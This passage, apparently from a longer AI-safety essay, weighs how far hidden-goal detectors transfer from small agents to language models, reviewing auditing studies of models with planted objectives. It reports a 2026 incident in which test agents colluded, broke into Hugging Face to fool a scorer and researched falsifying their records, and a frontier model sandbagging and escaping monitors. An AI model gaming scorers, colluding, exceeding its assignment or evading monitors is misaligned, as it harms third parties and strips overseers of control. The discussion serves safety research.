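If the detector works as well on language models as it did on small agents, consider 1,000 models. A hundred have a hidden goal, and 5 of those read clean. The other 900 do not, and 855 of those read clean. So the probability that a model with a clean reading has a hidden goal is

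$$\frac{5}{5+855} \approx 0.6\%.$$

Now suppose there is only a 50% chance that the detector transfers, and that otherwise it reads clean whatever the model contains. Averaging over the two cases, the number of models with a hidden goal that read clean is $0.5\times 5 + 0.5\times 100 = 52.5$. For models without one it is $0.5\times 855 + 0.5\times 900 = 877.5$. The probability becomes

$$\frac{52.5}{52.5+877.5} \approx 5.6\%.$$

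The reading has lowered the probability from 10% to 5.6%. Anyone who assumed that the detector transfers would have reported 0.6%, which is false reassurance by a factor of almost ten. This error arises even though the detector worked correctly on the systems where researchers developed it.

In general, if the detector transfers with probability $t$, the probability of a hidden goal after a clean reading is

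$$\frac{0.1\,(1-0.95t)}{0.1\,(1-0.95t)+0.9\,(1-0.05t)}.$$

The table also shows what happens if researchers improve the detector on small agents until it catches every hidden goal there.

| Chance that the detector transfers | Hidden goals caught where it works | Probability of a hidden goal after a clean reading |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 95% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 95% | 5.6% |
| 50% | 100% | 5.4% |

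Perfecting the detector on small agents would lower the probability by only 0.2 percentage points. Evidence that raised the chance of transfer from 50% to 90% would lower that probability by about 4 points. So once a detector works fairly well on small agents, researchers learn more by trying it on a different kind of network than by refining it further.

Doubt about transfer weakens a clean reading but not an alarm, provided that a detector that doesn't transfer always reads clean. With full transfer, the detector raises an alarm for 95 models with a hidden goal and 45 without, so an alarm means a 68% chance of a hidden goal. With a 50% chance of transfer, both numbers halve and the chance is still 68%. If a detector that doesn't transfer gave alarms at random, an alarm would be weaker evidence of a hidden goal. But when such a detector is likely to give no alarm, researchers can take alarms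 seriously long before they can trust clean readings.

The example also assumes that the detector is equally likely to transfer whether or not the model has a hidden goal. That may be too optimistic, because models with the most worrying goals may represent them in unfamiliar ways or be able to hide them. If the detector failed on 90% of models with a hidden goal and 50% of the others, a clean reading would lower the probability of a hidden goal only from 10% to 9.3%.

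Nanda's answer to unreliable detectors is to use several safeguards. He told Wiblin that finding deceptive AI "mediumly reliably" would be incredibly helpful, and that no field of safety should expect to provide certainty by itself. In the example, a second detector with the same error rates would lower the probability from 5.6% to 3.1% if the two failed independently, but only to 5.5% if they always failed on the same models. Two detectors developed on the same maze agent could easily share a weakness, so a second one developed on a different system would be more useful.

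### Language models with planted objectives

Researchers can now check a detector against a known answer in language models as well as in small agents. They can train an objective into a language model and ask other people to find it.

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, described such a test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model on text describing errors in reward models, the networks that predict people's ratings and supply the reward in training. They then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited errors that were described in the text but that it had not been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models rather than only a set of separate behaviors.

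Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to make the model misbehave, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only prompt the model, and it failed. The result shows that an audit can succeed, but it doesn't isolate the value of looking inside the network, because the fourth team also lacked the training data, which included the text about reward models.

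A single model can't show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They trained some models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and others on documents that described it. At first the models often admitted their hidden behaviour when asked, which would have made an audit unrealistically easy, so the researchers also trained them not to admit it.

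An automated investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then examined each model and submitted ten guesses, and an audit succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, audits succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which raised this to 58.0%, used another model to write many varied openings. The target continued these as plain text, outside its usual assistant role. Tools that used the target's activations did less well. Sparse autoencoders helped little, and a steering vector meant to make the model more honest lowered success to 22.3%.

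The differences between targets matter more for transfer. On models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession, tools that used activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on demonstrations, success stayed at about 34%. The best prompting tool succeeded in 86.6% of audits of the easiest group, but its advantage largely disappeared on the hardest group. All these targets came from the same 70-billion-parameter model and had the same 14 behaviours. If a tool can fail because the training method changed, it could certainly fail when the target changes from a maze network to a language model.

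Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the investigator, which sometimes underused the tool, failed to separate the evidence from noise or formed the wrong hypothesis. Tests on a small agent usually don't check whether an investigator can get from the evidence to the right conclusion, because the person reading the output already knows what to look for.

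A newer method tests whether a model already has a tendency by measuring how easily it learns it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, give a model blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but let training change only a random fraction of the available weights. A model that already has the behaviour somewhere should need fewer changes to show it everywhere. If $e_p$ is the model's score for the behaviour after training a fraction $p$ of those weights, the researchers calculate

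$$R_p = \frac{e_p}{e_1},$$

which compares the result with training all of them. (Alex Turner, who led the maze work, is one of the paper's authors.)

The researchers trained five models to misbehave only when told that nobody would review their answers, plus a well-behaved control for each. Ten ways of provoking the models through prompts failed to distinguish these models from the controls. When the researchers trained 5% of the weights, every model with a hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than its control did. This training also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the ordinary model they were based on, although the researchers had selected those seven because they showed their behaviours clearly.

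Critics can object that all such models are artificial. An AuditBench model plays a fictional assistant, and its makers trained the behaviour into it directly. A real hidden goal might leave different traces. The effect of training data in *The Model Organism Lottery* supports this worry. Kane and colleagues partly answer it by studying behaviour that nobody deliberately trained into the model. Qwen3.6, an open model with 35 billion weights, sometimes falsely claims to have run code, but only in response to prompts that are hard to find. After training on 5% of the weights, $R_p$ was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was 0.00 for lashing out in anger and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that a large search had not found in the model.

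This is good evidence that the method isn't limited to planted behaviours. The auditor doesn't have to know what triggers a behaviour, but does have to suspect the behaviour to write the examples. The researchers have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit. The tendency to make false claims about running code is also not obviously a goal.

The CoinRun agent is artificial too, but nobody trained it on examples of ignoring coins. Its habit of running right formed through reward, which is closer to how alignment researchers expect a real hidden goal to form. But the agent is the wrong kind of network, a weakness that a language model with a planted goal doesn't share. A detector that worked on both would be more trustworthy than one tested twice on either, because the two tests have different weaknesses.

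### What did transcripts reveal about the Hugging Face attack?

Researchers no longer need small agents to show that capable AI systems can act against their developers' intentions. The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, already graded incidents by how far agents had knowingly exceeded their instructions and by what they had done to avoid detection. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack.

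OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

The transcripts showed that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many had unintentionally been given impossible tasks. The agents already had a way to produce the required answers, but they expected the scorer to reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had first reported that they broke in to steal solutions to the tasks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Cotra (2026) writes in *The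 Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had assumed the same.

The agents were trying to get around a scoring check that OpenAI had not switched on, so someone who knew only the real scoring rule could not have explained their behavior. Their reasoning showed that they recognized the attack as outside their assignment and joined partly because they were inclined to help the other agents. Some ran experiments for the group that were likely to ruin their own tasks. Agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. In the cases the investigators saw, the stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people.

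This is strong evidence for studying frontier systems directly. The break-in was consistent with at least two motives, much as running right was consistent with two goals in CoinRun. Reading what the agents had written made it possible to tell the motives apart. It's hard to imagine an experiment on a maze agent that would have predicted the imaginary check or the help for other agents.

The transcripts were limited as evidence. Wijk and colleagues could not run the internal model responsible for most of the activity, so they couldn't vary its instructions to see whether its behaviour changed as the stated motives would predict. OpenAI could redact the findings, and it set the scope of the investigation, which excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The investigators also had so much text that they left much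 of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable and which ran on one of the models under test. In the forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader asked whether interpretability could help when reading all the transcripts is nearly impossible.

The transcripts therefore gave the agents' immediate reasons but not where their inclinations came from. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask both what "motives" drove such incidents and how training and deployment produced them. Small agents could still help with the question about training, because retraining them takes little compute. But an explanation of the CoinRun agent's failure wouldn't necessarily apply to this incident, which may be a different kind of failure. The CoinRun agent pursued something that earned no reward, whereas the agents in July were trying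 to get a passing score by means their developers didn't want.

### When written reasoning becomes harder to monitor

The investigation depended on agents that wrote down what they were doing. METR reported in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that AI review of GPT-5's reasoning had helped show that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. A year later, OpenAI was less confident about its newest model.

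OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, describes the model's reasoning as harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra can better control what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and on some sabotage tasks it escaped the company's monitors. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid messages in ordinary-looking text.

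These results come largely from tests in which people told the model to evade its monitors, so they show ability rather than inclination. OpenAI still considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But fewer flags are weaker evidence of good behaviour when a model is better at avoiding them, just as a clean reading is weaker evidence when the detector may not work. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* argues that some of the behaviour OpenAI counts as better alignment could be a warning sign, and that the company's claims about hidden messages go beyond its evidence.

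Changes to the architecture could weaken monitoring further. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) covers OpenAI's use of looped transformers, which run activations through the same layers repeatedly. The safety experts it cites mainly feared that other companies would extend the technique until models reasoned in steps no person could read. They were less worried about Astra's own reasoning.

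If frontier models came to reuse their layers and keep their plans in their activations, as the Sokoban agent does, the agent would become a somewhat better model of them. That would remove one of the differences that make transfer unlikely, though the Sokoban probes still might not work on a looped language model.

OpenAI says its results underscore the importance of auditing techniques that go beyond written reasoning, a conclusion that favours interpretability in general. Its overview describes behavioural tests and monitoring but doesn't mention any analysis of Astra's activations. OpenAI required Astra to pass alignment evaluations before using it widely inside the company, so such tests can now block a deployment.

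Anthropic has made more use of interpretability to assess its models. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. It examined features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", and used gradient-based attribution to identify those that affected the model's behaviour. The CoinRun group had used the same family of methods in 2020. It is unclear whether any company has decided to release or withhold a model because of findings like these, rather than using them to help explain behaviour that other tests had found.

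### Direct study or detectors that researchers can check?

People can reasonably draw opposite lessons from the events of 2026. On one view, researchers should study the systems they worry about, because those systems now misbehave in the open and leave records. An existence proof from a game adds little now that hundreds of agents have carried out a real attack. Simple methods have also done well, since reading transcripts corrected the account of the July incident and the best tools in AuditBench worked through prompts. Time is also short. Cotra thinks frontier agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company within six months, and she isn't sure there will be another warning as clear as this one.

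On the other view, the next dangerous system may not leave a readable record, so researchers need detectors that work without one. They have to develop these detectors on systems where they can check the answers. Nobody knows the goals of the agents that attacked Hugging Face well enough to score a detector against them. If a detector had found nothing in those agents' activations, researchers could not have told whether it had failed or there was nothing to find.

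The second view is a good argument for testbeds but a weaker one for small agents in particular. Researchers also know the right answer for language models with planted objectives, and a detector that works on those models would have to generalise less to work on a frontier model. Small agents remain useful for testing detectors on goals that form through reward alone. A detector that passed that test would then have to find planted objectives in language models, and later some natural behaviour that its developers didn't know about, before a clean reading on a frontier model could provide much reassurance. An alarm would deserve investigation even before the detector had passed these tests.
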